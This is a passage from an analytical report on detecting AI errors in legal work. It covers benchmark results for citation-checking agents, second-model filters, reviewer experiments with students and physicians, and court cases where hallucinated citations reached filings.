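precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41

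This agrees with the 40.8% that the researchers report. About six in every ten flags were false alarms.

Anthropic's Claude Code agent, using the newer Opus 4.8 model, had the best F1 score, at 68.8%. Its precision was much higher, at 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. F1 gives equal weight to precision and the share of errors found, but a user may not. A lawyer who fears sanctions might prefer the GPT-5 agent and put up with the false alarms, while a court clerk with hundreds of filings to screen might prefer Claude Code.

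Recall also depends on the type of error. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model.

| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 79% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 60% |
| Wrong page reference | 53% | 19% |

The perfect scores for non-existent cases may overstate how well the agents detect made-up citations. The researchers cited law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which an agent can reject without searching for the case. A made-up case in a real series of reports would be a harder test.

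Wrong page references were hard to catch because free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, a problem that a better model would not fix.

Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini wrongly flagged 66% of them, apparently treating a failed search as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often looked for other evidence, such as a later opinion that cited the same case. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could clear many of these flags quickly, but somebody without one might not be able to.

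Some alarms that looked false were correct. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten typing errors in the original briefs, including misspelled case names and wrong volume numbers. The lawyers who filed the briefs had missed these errors years before AI drafting began.

### Why false alarms would be worse in ordinary filings

Half of the brief excerpts in this test contain an inserted error, and about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset are wrong. The share of wrong citations should be much smaller in most filings. Precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the checker works equally well, because there are more correct citations for it to flag by mistake.

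Suppose a checker catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct citations (the 10% is invented). The table shows its results for 100 citations.

| Wrong citations | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 5 | 89% |
| 25 | 21 | 7.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 9.8 | 15% |

In the last row, the reviewer checks eleven or twelve flags to find one or two errors. That may still be quicker than checking all 100 citations, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop taking the flags seriously.

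A law firm therefore cannot use the benchmark precision of 41% to predict how many false alarms it will get. Estimating that would require running the checker on ordinary filings and investigating the flags. The checker could also do worse on longer documents. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, while the excerpts typically have two. Even on these short excerpts, the GPT-5 agent reached its limit of 30 steps 29.5% of the time, and running out of steps accounted for more than a third of the missed errors that the researchers analysed.

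### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Part of the agent's difficulty is finding the right document. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) removed that difficulty by giving seven models the full text of a decision from New York's highest court and a one-line claim about it. Each model had to say whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. An AI model had altered three-quarters of the test's 3,396 claims so that the decision no longer supported them.

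The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though the researchers had also used it to help build the dataset. All the models but one reached at least 90%. The models were much better at noticing a contradiction than a lack of support. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. The weakest, Llama 3.3, accepted almost half of the claims that the decision did not address.

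According to Demir and Canbaz, one cause is that models use their general legal knowledge when they should rely only on the document. In their example, a claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the statute, but the statute does concern that offence, and most of the models accepted the claim. A lawyer might well accept it too, so if other claims in the test are like this, the models' real error rate is somewhat lower than the reported one. Relying on general knowledge is still dangerous when a proposition is good law but does not appear in the cited case.

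### Using a second model as a filter

A cheap way to catch errors is to accept an answer only when two models agree on it. Demir tested this in October 2026 using passages from court opinions that described a cited case's holding, with the description blanked out. The models had to pick the missing holding from a list or answer that none of the options was right. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir left the correct holding off the list, so "none" was the right answer. The six text-generating models still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of these passages.

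The most accurate of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of items when working alone. Demir then added a much cheaper "decision model", which gives a probability for each option and writes no text. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if both models chose the same option, and sent the other items to a person. Wrong holdings fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

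For every 1,000 items, the filter prevented about 90 wrong citations and caused about 97 needless reviews. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and a needless review takes a few minutes. Demir found no published estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review, and the difference will depend on whether the work is a student's memo or an appeal. The ratio of prevented errors to needless reviews would also change if the right holding were missing less often than in this test, where Demir removed it from almost a third of the items.

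### Looking for what is missing

All of these checks start from something on the page. The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where AI tools write notes of consultations and a second model, an AI judge, compares the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score. A judge that guessed would score 0.5. Across eight designs, judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

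Neither rewording the instructions nor having model judges vote solved the problem. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Doctors in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that human reviewers may not share this weakness.

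The same approach could work in law when the output can be compared with a fixed record, though it would be harder to apply to a brief. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that flags omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony so that a person can check them.

### Why two checkers catch less than their rates suggest

If one checker misses 20% of errors and a second also misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 4% get past both. That is correct only if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. The general formula is:

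share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those misses that the second also misses

If the second checker misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, 12% of all errors get past both, three times the 4% that simple multiplication predicts. If it misses all of them, it adds nothing. Checkers tend to miss the same errors because some are harder for any checker to catch, and because models learn from similar text and rely on the same databases.

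The two models in Demir's filter often made the same mistakes. The filter let through about half of Gemini's wrong answers because the second model had picked the same wrong holding. The second model was wrong on only about 27% of all items, so if its mistakes had been unrelated to Gemini's, it would have matched at most about a quarter of Gemini's wrong answers.

The seven models that Demir and Canbaz tested also made overlapping errors. Based on their separate error rates, if their errors were independent, there would be about a one in 25,000 chance of all seven misjudging even one claim in the dataset. They all misjudged eight. Some of the eight may have debatable labels, but shared mistakes are clearly more common than chance would explain. Still, on most of the difficult claims, only some of the models were wrong, so a second opinion was often useful.

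In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all eleven together caught 93. If their misses had been unrelated, the systems together should have caught practically everything. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Together the systems also produced about 3,600 comments, many presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

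To find out what a second checker adds, an office should therefore test both checkers on the same set of known errors and count how many both miss. This also applies when the second checker is a person, because a reviewer who looks up cases in the same free database as the software will run into the same gaps.

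## Do reviewers catch AI errors in controlled experiments?

In the most relevant experiment so far, law students caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that students working without the assistant judged correctly. Most other trials of AI-assisted legal work graded the finished product, so they show whether AI makes the work better or faster, but not how many AI errors people notice.

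### The Los Angeles experiment

The students in this experiment reviewed requests for default judgments from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. California law lists what a debt buyer must show. Worledge and colleagues worked with the court to group these rules, and one procedural check, into seven requirements:

- the amount requested does not exceed the amount in the original complaint;
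- the file contains a contract or account statement showing that the debtor agreed to the debt;
- somebody who knows the business records has signed a sworn declaration;
- evidence supports the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt;
- evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it;
- evidence supports the debtor's last known address;
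- evidence supports the list of companies that have owned the debt since the lender wrote it off.

The assistant breaks each requirement into smaller questions. For each question, it searches the file for the most relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out the passages it needs. The software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation and an explanation with links. Checking passages against the file makes invented quotations unlikely, so the assistant's mistakes should mostly come from overlooking a page or misjudging what a passage proves.

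The researchers recruited 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. All of them first had 80 minutes of in-person training, which the researchers designed with a court attorney who specialises in default judgments. The students practised on acceptable and defective files, asked questions and received printed reference sheets. The two groups then went to separate rooms and used websites with the same checklist and case files, but only the assisted group's website showed the AI's recommendations.

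Each student reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases and had up to 10 minutes for each. When the time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied. This rule makes slow reviewers look lenient, so it may have lowered recall among the students without AI, who took longer.

The number of reviews is hard to reconcile with this description. If 33 students in each group had reviewed 12 cases each, each group would have produced 396 reviews. The paper analyses 204, the number 17 students would have produced. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the difference, because 12 cases at 10 minutes each take two hours, and the four-hour session left more than two and a half hours after the training. The paper says that some cases went to more than one student, but doesn't explain what happened to the other reviews. If the researchers left some out, the reasons matter, because the randomly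 assigned groups may not be comparable if reviews were dropped from each for different reasons.

### Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms

With the assistant, the students' average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%. (The paper's abstract reports the relative increase, 6.0%.) They also spent 12.8 seconds less on each requirement, a 25.9% reduction. This implies that all seven requirements took just under six minutes per case without the assistant and a little over four minutes with it.

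The students saved the most time, about 30% or more, on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. They saved less time on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and very little on finding proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which is usually in one place. The savings on the last two requirements could be due to chance.

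The table shows each group's precision and recall in rejecting defective files. The two requirements missing from the table had no defects in the sample.

| Requirement | Reviews of defective files | Precision without AI | Precision with AI | Recall without AI | Recall with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 41% | 57% | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 34% | 57% | 68% | 63% |
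| Request matches complaint | 18 | 46% | 49% | 61% | 94% |
| Balance at write-off | 14 | 30% | 57% | 79% | 86% |
| Ownership of the debt | 6 | 12% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

These rates imply that the students without AI missed 22 of the 89 defects and those with AI missed 14. Unjustified rejections fell much further, from about 140 to about 75, and account for roughly nine-tenths of the reduction in mistakes. That is useful to a court, because every unjustified rejection creates work and delays a valid claim. But the gain in accuracy matters less to people who mainly worry about debtors losing to defective claims, since the assistant helped students catch only eight more defects.

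Recall fell on one requirement, the debtor's address, from 68% among students without AI (13 of 19 defects) to 63% among those with it (12 of 19). With so few defects, the true recall of either group could plausibly be anywhere from the low forties to the low eighties. Reliably detecting a fall of five points would take about 1,400 reviews of defective files in each group. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the assistant made students worse at checking addresses, but it cannot rule this out.

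The largest rise in recall is also uncertain. With the assistant, students noticed 17 of the 18 requests that did not match the complaint, compared with 11 without it. According to the paper, the apparent changes in recall on this requirement, the last payment and the address come from "only one or two cases". The six extra catches could come from so few cases only if several students had reviewed the same defective file, which would make them weaker evidence than six catches in six different files.

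### Did the students catch the assistant's own mistakes?

The table covers only flaws in the creditors' paperwork. To study over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked only at the recommendations the assistant got wrong. For each requirement, they counted how many of these the students with AI corrected and how many of the same items the students without AI judged correctly.

Suppose the assistant gave a wrong recommendation on 20 files. If the students who saw it corrected 12 of them, their detection rate was 60%. If students without AI judged 15 of the same files correctly, the assistant appears to have led its users into three mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. (These figures are invented.)

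In the experiment, the students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they tended to do slightly worse on these files than the students who had not seen the wrong recommendation. The difference was only a few cases per requirement. The paper reports these results in a chart and does not state an overall detection rate.

When the assistant was right and the students without AI were wrong, the students with AI usually agreed with the assistant. Their overall accuracy improved because they gained more from these cases than they lost by relying on it too much.

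The students' review can also be judged by how much they improved on the assistant's own answers. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and the students who used it were about one percentage point more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The paper's rounded accuracy figures suggest that students who used the assistant introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected. Each group's 204 reviews involved about 1,430 decisions on the requirements. The assistant was wrong on roughly 100 of them, and the students who used it were wrong on roughly 90. If these students corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, as the paper reports, they must also have replaced about 40 or more correct recommendations with wrong answers. When they compared the request with the complaint, they were less accurate than the assistant alone, at 91% compared with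 93%.

Some of these mistakes may be debatable. Research assistants trained on the requirements produced the answer key, and any two of them agreed on an average requirement about 95% of the time. The students with AI agreed with the key almost as often, at 94%, so the assistant and its users may have had little room to score higher.

The paper also does not separate defective files that the assistant passed from valid files that it flagged. Correcting a wrongly passed file protects a defendant who isn't there to object, while correcting a false flag saves the creditor from an unnecessary rejection. Most files met most requirements, so many of the mistakes that students corrected may have been false flags. To know how well review protects defendants, a court would need a separate detection rate for the defects that the assistant missed.

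### How well did the court do without AI?

The court's own decisions, made without AI, provide a baseline for AI-assisted review. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 granted judgments and found that 4% of the files, about eight, had defects that should have prevented judgment. This is a lower bound, because they did not count unclear evidence as an error. If 4% of 30,000 requests a year have such defects, the court could be granting about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse.

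An audit of granted judgments leaves out the files the court rejected, so it cannot by itself show how often the court catches a defect. But 92 of the files came from a random sample of requests, none of which the court had rejected for failing the requirements in the audit. Six of the 92 had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students without AI rejected the file in 8 of their 11 reviews involving a defect this serious, and the students with AI did so in 9 of 11.

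The students had several advantages over the court's attorneys. They used a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include, and had up to 10 minutes per case, compared with about four for the attorneys. They had also just finished their training and knew they were taking part in a study. The attorneys, though, often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The samples are tiny and many conditions differ, but the gap between the court and the students without AI is much larger than the gap between the two groups of students. A checklist and a few more minutes could improve the court's review more than the assistant would, although the experiment did not test this.

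It is also unclear how the assistant would perform under the court's time limit. Worledge and colleagues suggest that people without AI might not finish a thorough review in four minutes, so the assistant could help them catch more defects than it did in the experiment. But hurried reviewers might open fewer of the links and accept more of the assistant's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

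A single session also cannot show whether reviewers come to trust the assistant too much or too little after months of use. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Reading with AI: faster, but with no errors to catch

Summaries are well suited to testing review because a reader can compare them with the original. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested AI summaries and highlighting with 206 law students in *Building a Better Lawyer*, but chose material that gave the students few or no AI errors to find.

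In early 2022, the students read three legal complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) and answered questions about them. Some questions had definite answers, such as the state where a company had an address for service. The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive no AI help, a one-sentence summary, highlighting in the text, or both the summary and the highlighting. The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

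Highlighting alone reduced the average time by 29.7%, from about 22 minutes to 16. Summaries alone did not reduce it, and students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups, and highlighting did not make students less likely to read to the end of a complaint.

These results measure speed and the quality of the answers. They don't show whether reviewers catch AI errors, because the researchers used only summaries that two attorneys had both rated as ready to publish. The researchers acknowledge this limit and call the effect of AI mistakes a key question for later research.

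The summaries were chosen after two expert attorneys had independently rated summaries of 100 complaints. Both approved 58 of the summaries and at least one approved 91, so they disagreed about 33. Even for a one-sentence summary, whether the AI output passed review often depended on which expert checked it. The 42 summaries that at least one attorney did not approve would have been good material for an experiment on catching errors.

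Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study, from 2021, in which two legally trained specialists checked AI summaries for correctness and writing quality as part of their normal work. Highlighting reduced the average time per summary from 148 seconds to 83, and the specialists said it made them trust the summaries more. The researchers had no scores for how well the specialists did the checks, so the highlighting may have helped them check the same things faster or led them to check less.

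### Drafting with AI: better work, unknown detection

In several trials at American law schools, researchers have asked students to draft documents with AI. Each student is both the user and the reviewer, and the researchers grade what the student hands in.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2023. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota drafted a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. After several hours of training on GPT-4, they did each task with or without it. The graders did not know which documents were written with AI.

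GPT-4 made the students 12% to 32% faster, depending on the task. Its effect on quality was small and inconsistent, ranging from a gain of 0.24 to a loss of 0.07 on a four-point scale. On the tasks where it helped most, weaker students gained more than stronger ones.

The students also guessed correctly which tasks GPT-4 had helped them with most, before they knew their grades. But someone who knows that a tool is better at contracts than at memos may still miss a wrong clause in a contract. The headline results measure final quality and time, not how often the students noticed GPT-4's mistakes.

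*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with newer tools. It compared students working without AI with students using o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that draws on a database of legal sources. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students from two law schools took part, and that both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six assignments. According to the published paper, productivity rose in five of the six, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%.

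This trial came closer to measuring detection because the researchers looked for hallucinations in the finished work. According to an earlier summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the work students did with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while the work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as the work done without AI.

Hallucinations in the students' finished work are errors they had a chance to remove but did not. Counting them does not give a detection rate unless somebody also counts the errors in the original AI output. For example, if five invented sources remained in work done with o1-preview, its users might have removed 15 of 20, a detection rate of 75%, or none of five, a rate of zero. The low number of hallucinations among Vincent AI's users could likewise mean that the tool rarely invented anything or that the students checked its output well. A future trial could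 settle this by saving each AI draft and comparing it with the document the student submitted.

### When AI revises a good draft

A trial published in April 2026 found signs that people sometimes accept AI changes that make their own work worse. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, all at the University of Minnesota, gave about 100 second- and third-year law students a series of tasks on an unfamiliar topic, legal restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it is sold. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's review of the study, describes four stages:

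1. The students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo explaining the legal rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. All of them answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's problem in a second memo, again without AI.
4. They all had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The students who used AI in the first stage wrote much better memos, and they also did better in the third stage, when nobody had AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They had told the AI group to read the sources and check Gemini's output against them, so this result doesn't apply to people who just copy an answer.

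The final stage is more relevant to review. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that students with weak memos often improved them with AI, while students with strong memos sometimes made theirs worse. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz suggested, while calling it speculation, that AI can subtly change the wording so that a precise sentence becomes ambiguous, and that tired students with little time left deferred to it too much. This ambiguity is hard to notice in one's own writing because the writer already knows what the sentence is supposed to mean.

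Regression to the mean could also explain at least part of the pattern. Grades are partly a matter of luck, and memos with the highest grades are more likely than others to have benefited from good luck. If researchers grade a second version of the same memos, the best ones will tend to score lower and the worst ones higher, even if the revision changed nothing important. A comparison group that revised without AI would show how much of the pattern this effect explains, but every student used AI in the final stage.

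This stage measured the quality of the final memos, but not how many harmful changes Gemini proposed or how many the students rejected. The result still suggests a risk that a revised memo could be less accurate than the version the lawyer wrote alone even if it cites only real sources, which a check for invented cases would not catch.

### A comparison from medicine

Medical researchers have measured more directly what professionals do when AI gives them wrong advice. Medical work differs from checking a brief, so the numbers don't apply to lawyers, but the experiments show what can be learned by testing whether people detect errors.

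In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors.

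The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the assistant then gave wrong advice, they kept their correct answer in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%) and abandoned it in the other 17.

That 64.6% measures how well the physicians resisted advice that contradicted something they knew, and it leaves out the cases where the physician and the assistant were both wrong at first. The published counts imply that the assistant was wrong in 92 decisions, and that the physicians ended up with the right answer in only 31 of them (34%). This lower figure is closer to the detection rate that matters to a patient or a law firm's client, because a reviewer may also have to catch errors on questions they would have got wrong alone.

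The counts also imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. In the Los Angeles experiment, the students were slightly more accurate than their assistant. One possible reason for the difference is that the students could find the answer in the file, while the physicians often had to rely on their own medical knowledge.

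Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one. They kept 23 of 25 correct answers when they saw no source that supported the wrong answer, but only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing sources. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in a source, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

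The same risk could arise in law, where AI tools often cite real cases for claims the cases do not support. A link to the source lets a careful reviewer find the mistake, but it may reassure one who skims the source and sees the expected words. Worledge and colleagues added citations to their assistant because earlier research had found that giving people evidence they can check reduces over-reliance. Both findings can be true if citations help people who read the sources critically but mislead people who don't.

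Researchers can plant errors, known as seeded errors, to test whether reviewers catch particular kinds of mistake. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 study, cited by Fox and colleagues, and found that physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Both rates could be low, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many errors the physicians missed. A doctor checking a note also has a more limited task than a lawyer who has to think of a precedent that could be anywhere in a legal database.

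### No similar test of practising lawyers

A search found no experiment in which practising lawyers reviewed AI-assisted work containing seeded errors. This is consistent with the gap in the evidence that Williams describes. The Los Angeles experiment, which Williams's review does not cover, is a partial exception because its researchers counted how many wrong recommendations the students corrected.

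The Los Angeles result does not show how well lawyers who draft with AI catch its errors. The students answered fixed questions about a closed file, and the software removed any quotation it could not find there. They did not have to check whether a case existed, whether it supported an argument or whether the draft had left out a better case.

Researchers who use an AI tool's natural mistakes, as the Los Angeles team did, get a realistic mix of errors but may get very few of the most serious ones. If they plant errors instead, they can include enough of each kind to calculate separate detection rates, but the results then depend on how realistic the errors are and how hard they are to spot. To test lawyers, researchers could add invented cases, altered quotations and misstated holdings to otherwise sound drafts, remove relevant precedents, and include some drafts with no errors to measure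 false alarms. They would also need to set realistic deadlines and not tell the lawyers that the test is about errors, because people who expect mistakes will probably look harder for them than usual.

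## What do court filings with undetected AI errors show about review?

In the best-documented cases of AI errors reaching a court record, someone had usually skipped a check they were supposed to do. There is less evidence of people doing a check and missing the errors, and court papers rarely show how thorough such a check was. Public counts of these cases don't provide this missing evidence, because they cover only errors that got past review and that someone later noticed.

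### Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. The firm represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. It asked the judge to grant some orders *ex parte*, meaning without first hearing the other side.

The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed errors in the motion and told Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who took responsibility, learned of them on the evening of 16 April. Two days later, he admitted in a letter to the judge that some were AI hallucinations (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026).

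The firm requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use generative AI tools, and teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual also requires them to check all AI output independently. Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies were not followed on this motion.

The firm also has a general procedure for reviewing legal citations. Dietderich wrote that this review "did not identify" the AI errors, or other errors that people seem to have made at least partly by hand. His wording implies that somebody reviewed the citations and missed the errors, but he did not explain who reviewed them, how much time they had or whether they opened every case.

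News reports differ on the number of errors. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports 42 inaccuracies in the motion, while Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* counts roughly 40 corrections across several documents. The firm's own schedule supports the second account. Of its 42 entries, 21 concern the motion and 21 concern five other filings in the case. Some entries correct several errors, so the total number of errors is higher than 42.

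The schedule does not mark which errors came from AI. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors*, reports that the tools fabricated citations, misquoted authorities and generated non-existent sources. But Dietderich listed those three items in the letter as a definition of hallucination and did not specify which of them occurred.

The corrections to the motion vary greatly in importance. One changes capital letters in a quotation. Another removes a claim that section 1519(b) of the US Bankruptcy Code expressly permits relief "on an ex parte basis". The firm had used that claim to support its request for an order without notice. Looking up the cited cases would not have exposed the error, because it concerned a statute.

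The 21 entries outside the motion came from the firm's second review of everything it had filed in the case. They include wrong paragraph numbers, wrong titles for reports by the United Nations and Amnesty International, and a citation that confuses a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule. The firm believes that none came from AI and describes nearly all as clerical or non-substantive. If it is right, its ordinary checks also missed errors in 21 passages that people had written. Readers can't calculate a detection rate from the schedule, because nobody outside the firm knows how many errors the reviewers removed before filing.

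### Leiske v. Kidd: a correction that kept the false law

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees, the errors survived a correction by a lawyer who had been told where they were. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge's order on the matter, gives the sequence:

- On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief.
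- On 27 January, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal claims in it.
- On 28 January, the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted using generative AI to revise the text without verifying the citations. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version. The defendants replied the same day that it still misdescribed some of the cases.
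- On 29 January, he insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

The corrected brief still contained the false statements of law, but without quotation marks. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else, almost always share a financial interest with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

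This edit made the error harder to find, because it turned a misquotation into a misstated holding.

Will ordered the lawyer to explain why he had kept the false statements, and whether he had read the cases himself when he made the correction. In its account of the outcome, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's article, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, given the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

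Other people therefore checked the original brief, but the lawyer responsible for it skipped his own check. Brinsa does not explain whether the junior attorney and the paralegal missed the errors or caught some that nobody then fixed. Will had asked about this too, requiring the lawyer to say whether the final brief included the paralegal's edits.

The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not hold his firm jointly responsible. The firm had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The court accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances that excused the firm. They were good evidence that the firm took its duties seriously, but they did not keep the false statements out of the brief.

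Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes another failed correction. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen: four signatures and no check

In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which a lawyer ignored her firm's verification policy, both sides cited invented cases. The sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lists four in two filings for the city and two in a filing for Withers, who was suing the city over legal fees.

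Each side had a lawyer from another state who drafted the papers and a local lawyer who also signed them. Under the court's rules, the local lawyer remains responsible for how the case is conducted. Two lawyers therefore had a duty to check each filing, but none of the four checked the citations.

The lawyer who drafted the city's papers, a partner in a Texas firm, had relied on legal research software. She told the judge that the software was built for the places where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, then contradicted herself when the judge expressed concern. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output. The local lawyer on her side did not know the papers were being filed, and had previously let her add his signature to documents he had not read.

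Withers's drafter had used a program that writes legal documents. The judge did not believe her claim that she had not known AI could invent cases. Her local colleague had discussed the substance of the drafts with her but had not looked up the citations.

The second signature added no protection because the local lawyers relied on the drafters, who relied on the software. Withers's lawyers, on the opposing side, responded to a motion that cited a non-existent case, apparently without noticing. The judge discovered the problem while trying to find the cases. All four lawyers first learned that their own filings cited invented cases from the judge's order of 10 December 2025, five weeks after the first of these filings.

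The judge cancelled the trial. On 8 June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and fined the city's drafter $3,500, Withers's drafter $2,500 and each local lawyer $1,000. The city's drafter had argued that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake, but the judge gave her no credit for that.

Other courts have been easier on local lawyers. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

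Being caught does not always make a lawyer start checking. The drafter of the filing in *Withers* apologised at a public hearing in January 2026, but made the same mistake in March, when she filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. She admitted there that she had not verified the AI's work. The fines in *Withers* came later, so this doesn't show that fines fail to deter.

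Lawyers may also skip a check because they think the software has done it. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited non-existent authorities across eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself.

### Two court rulings that skipped the usual review

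Two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 because of errors in drafts that their staff had prepared with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them, and in October they explained what had happened.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a lawsuit by CorMedix shareholders. He had banned this, but only verbally. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but this one was placed on the public record on 30 June before any of this review. On 22 July the company's lawyer wrote to the court about the errors. According to Grassley (2025), these included quotations attributed to the defendants that they said they had never made, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated case outcomes. Neals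 withdrew the opinion the next day (ABA Journal, *federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*).

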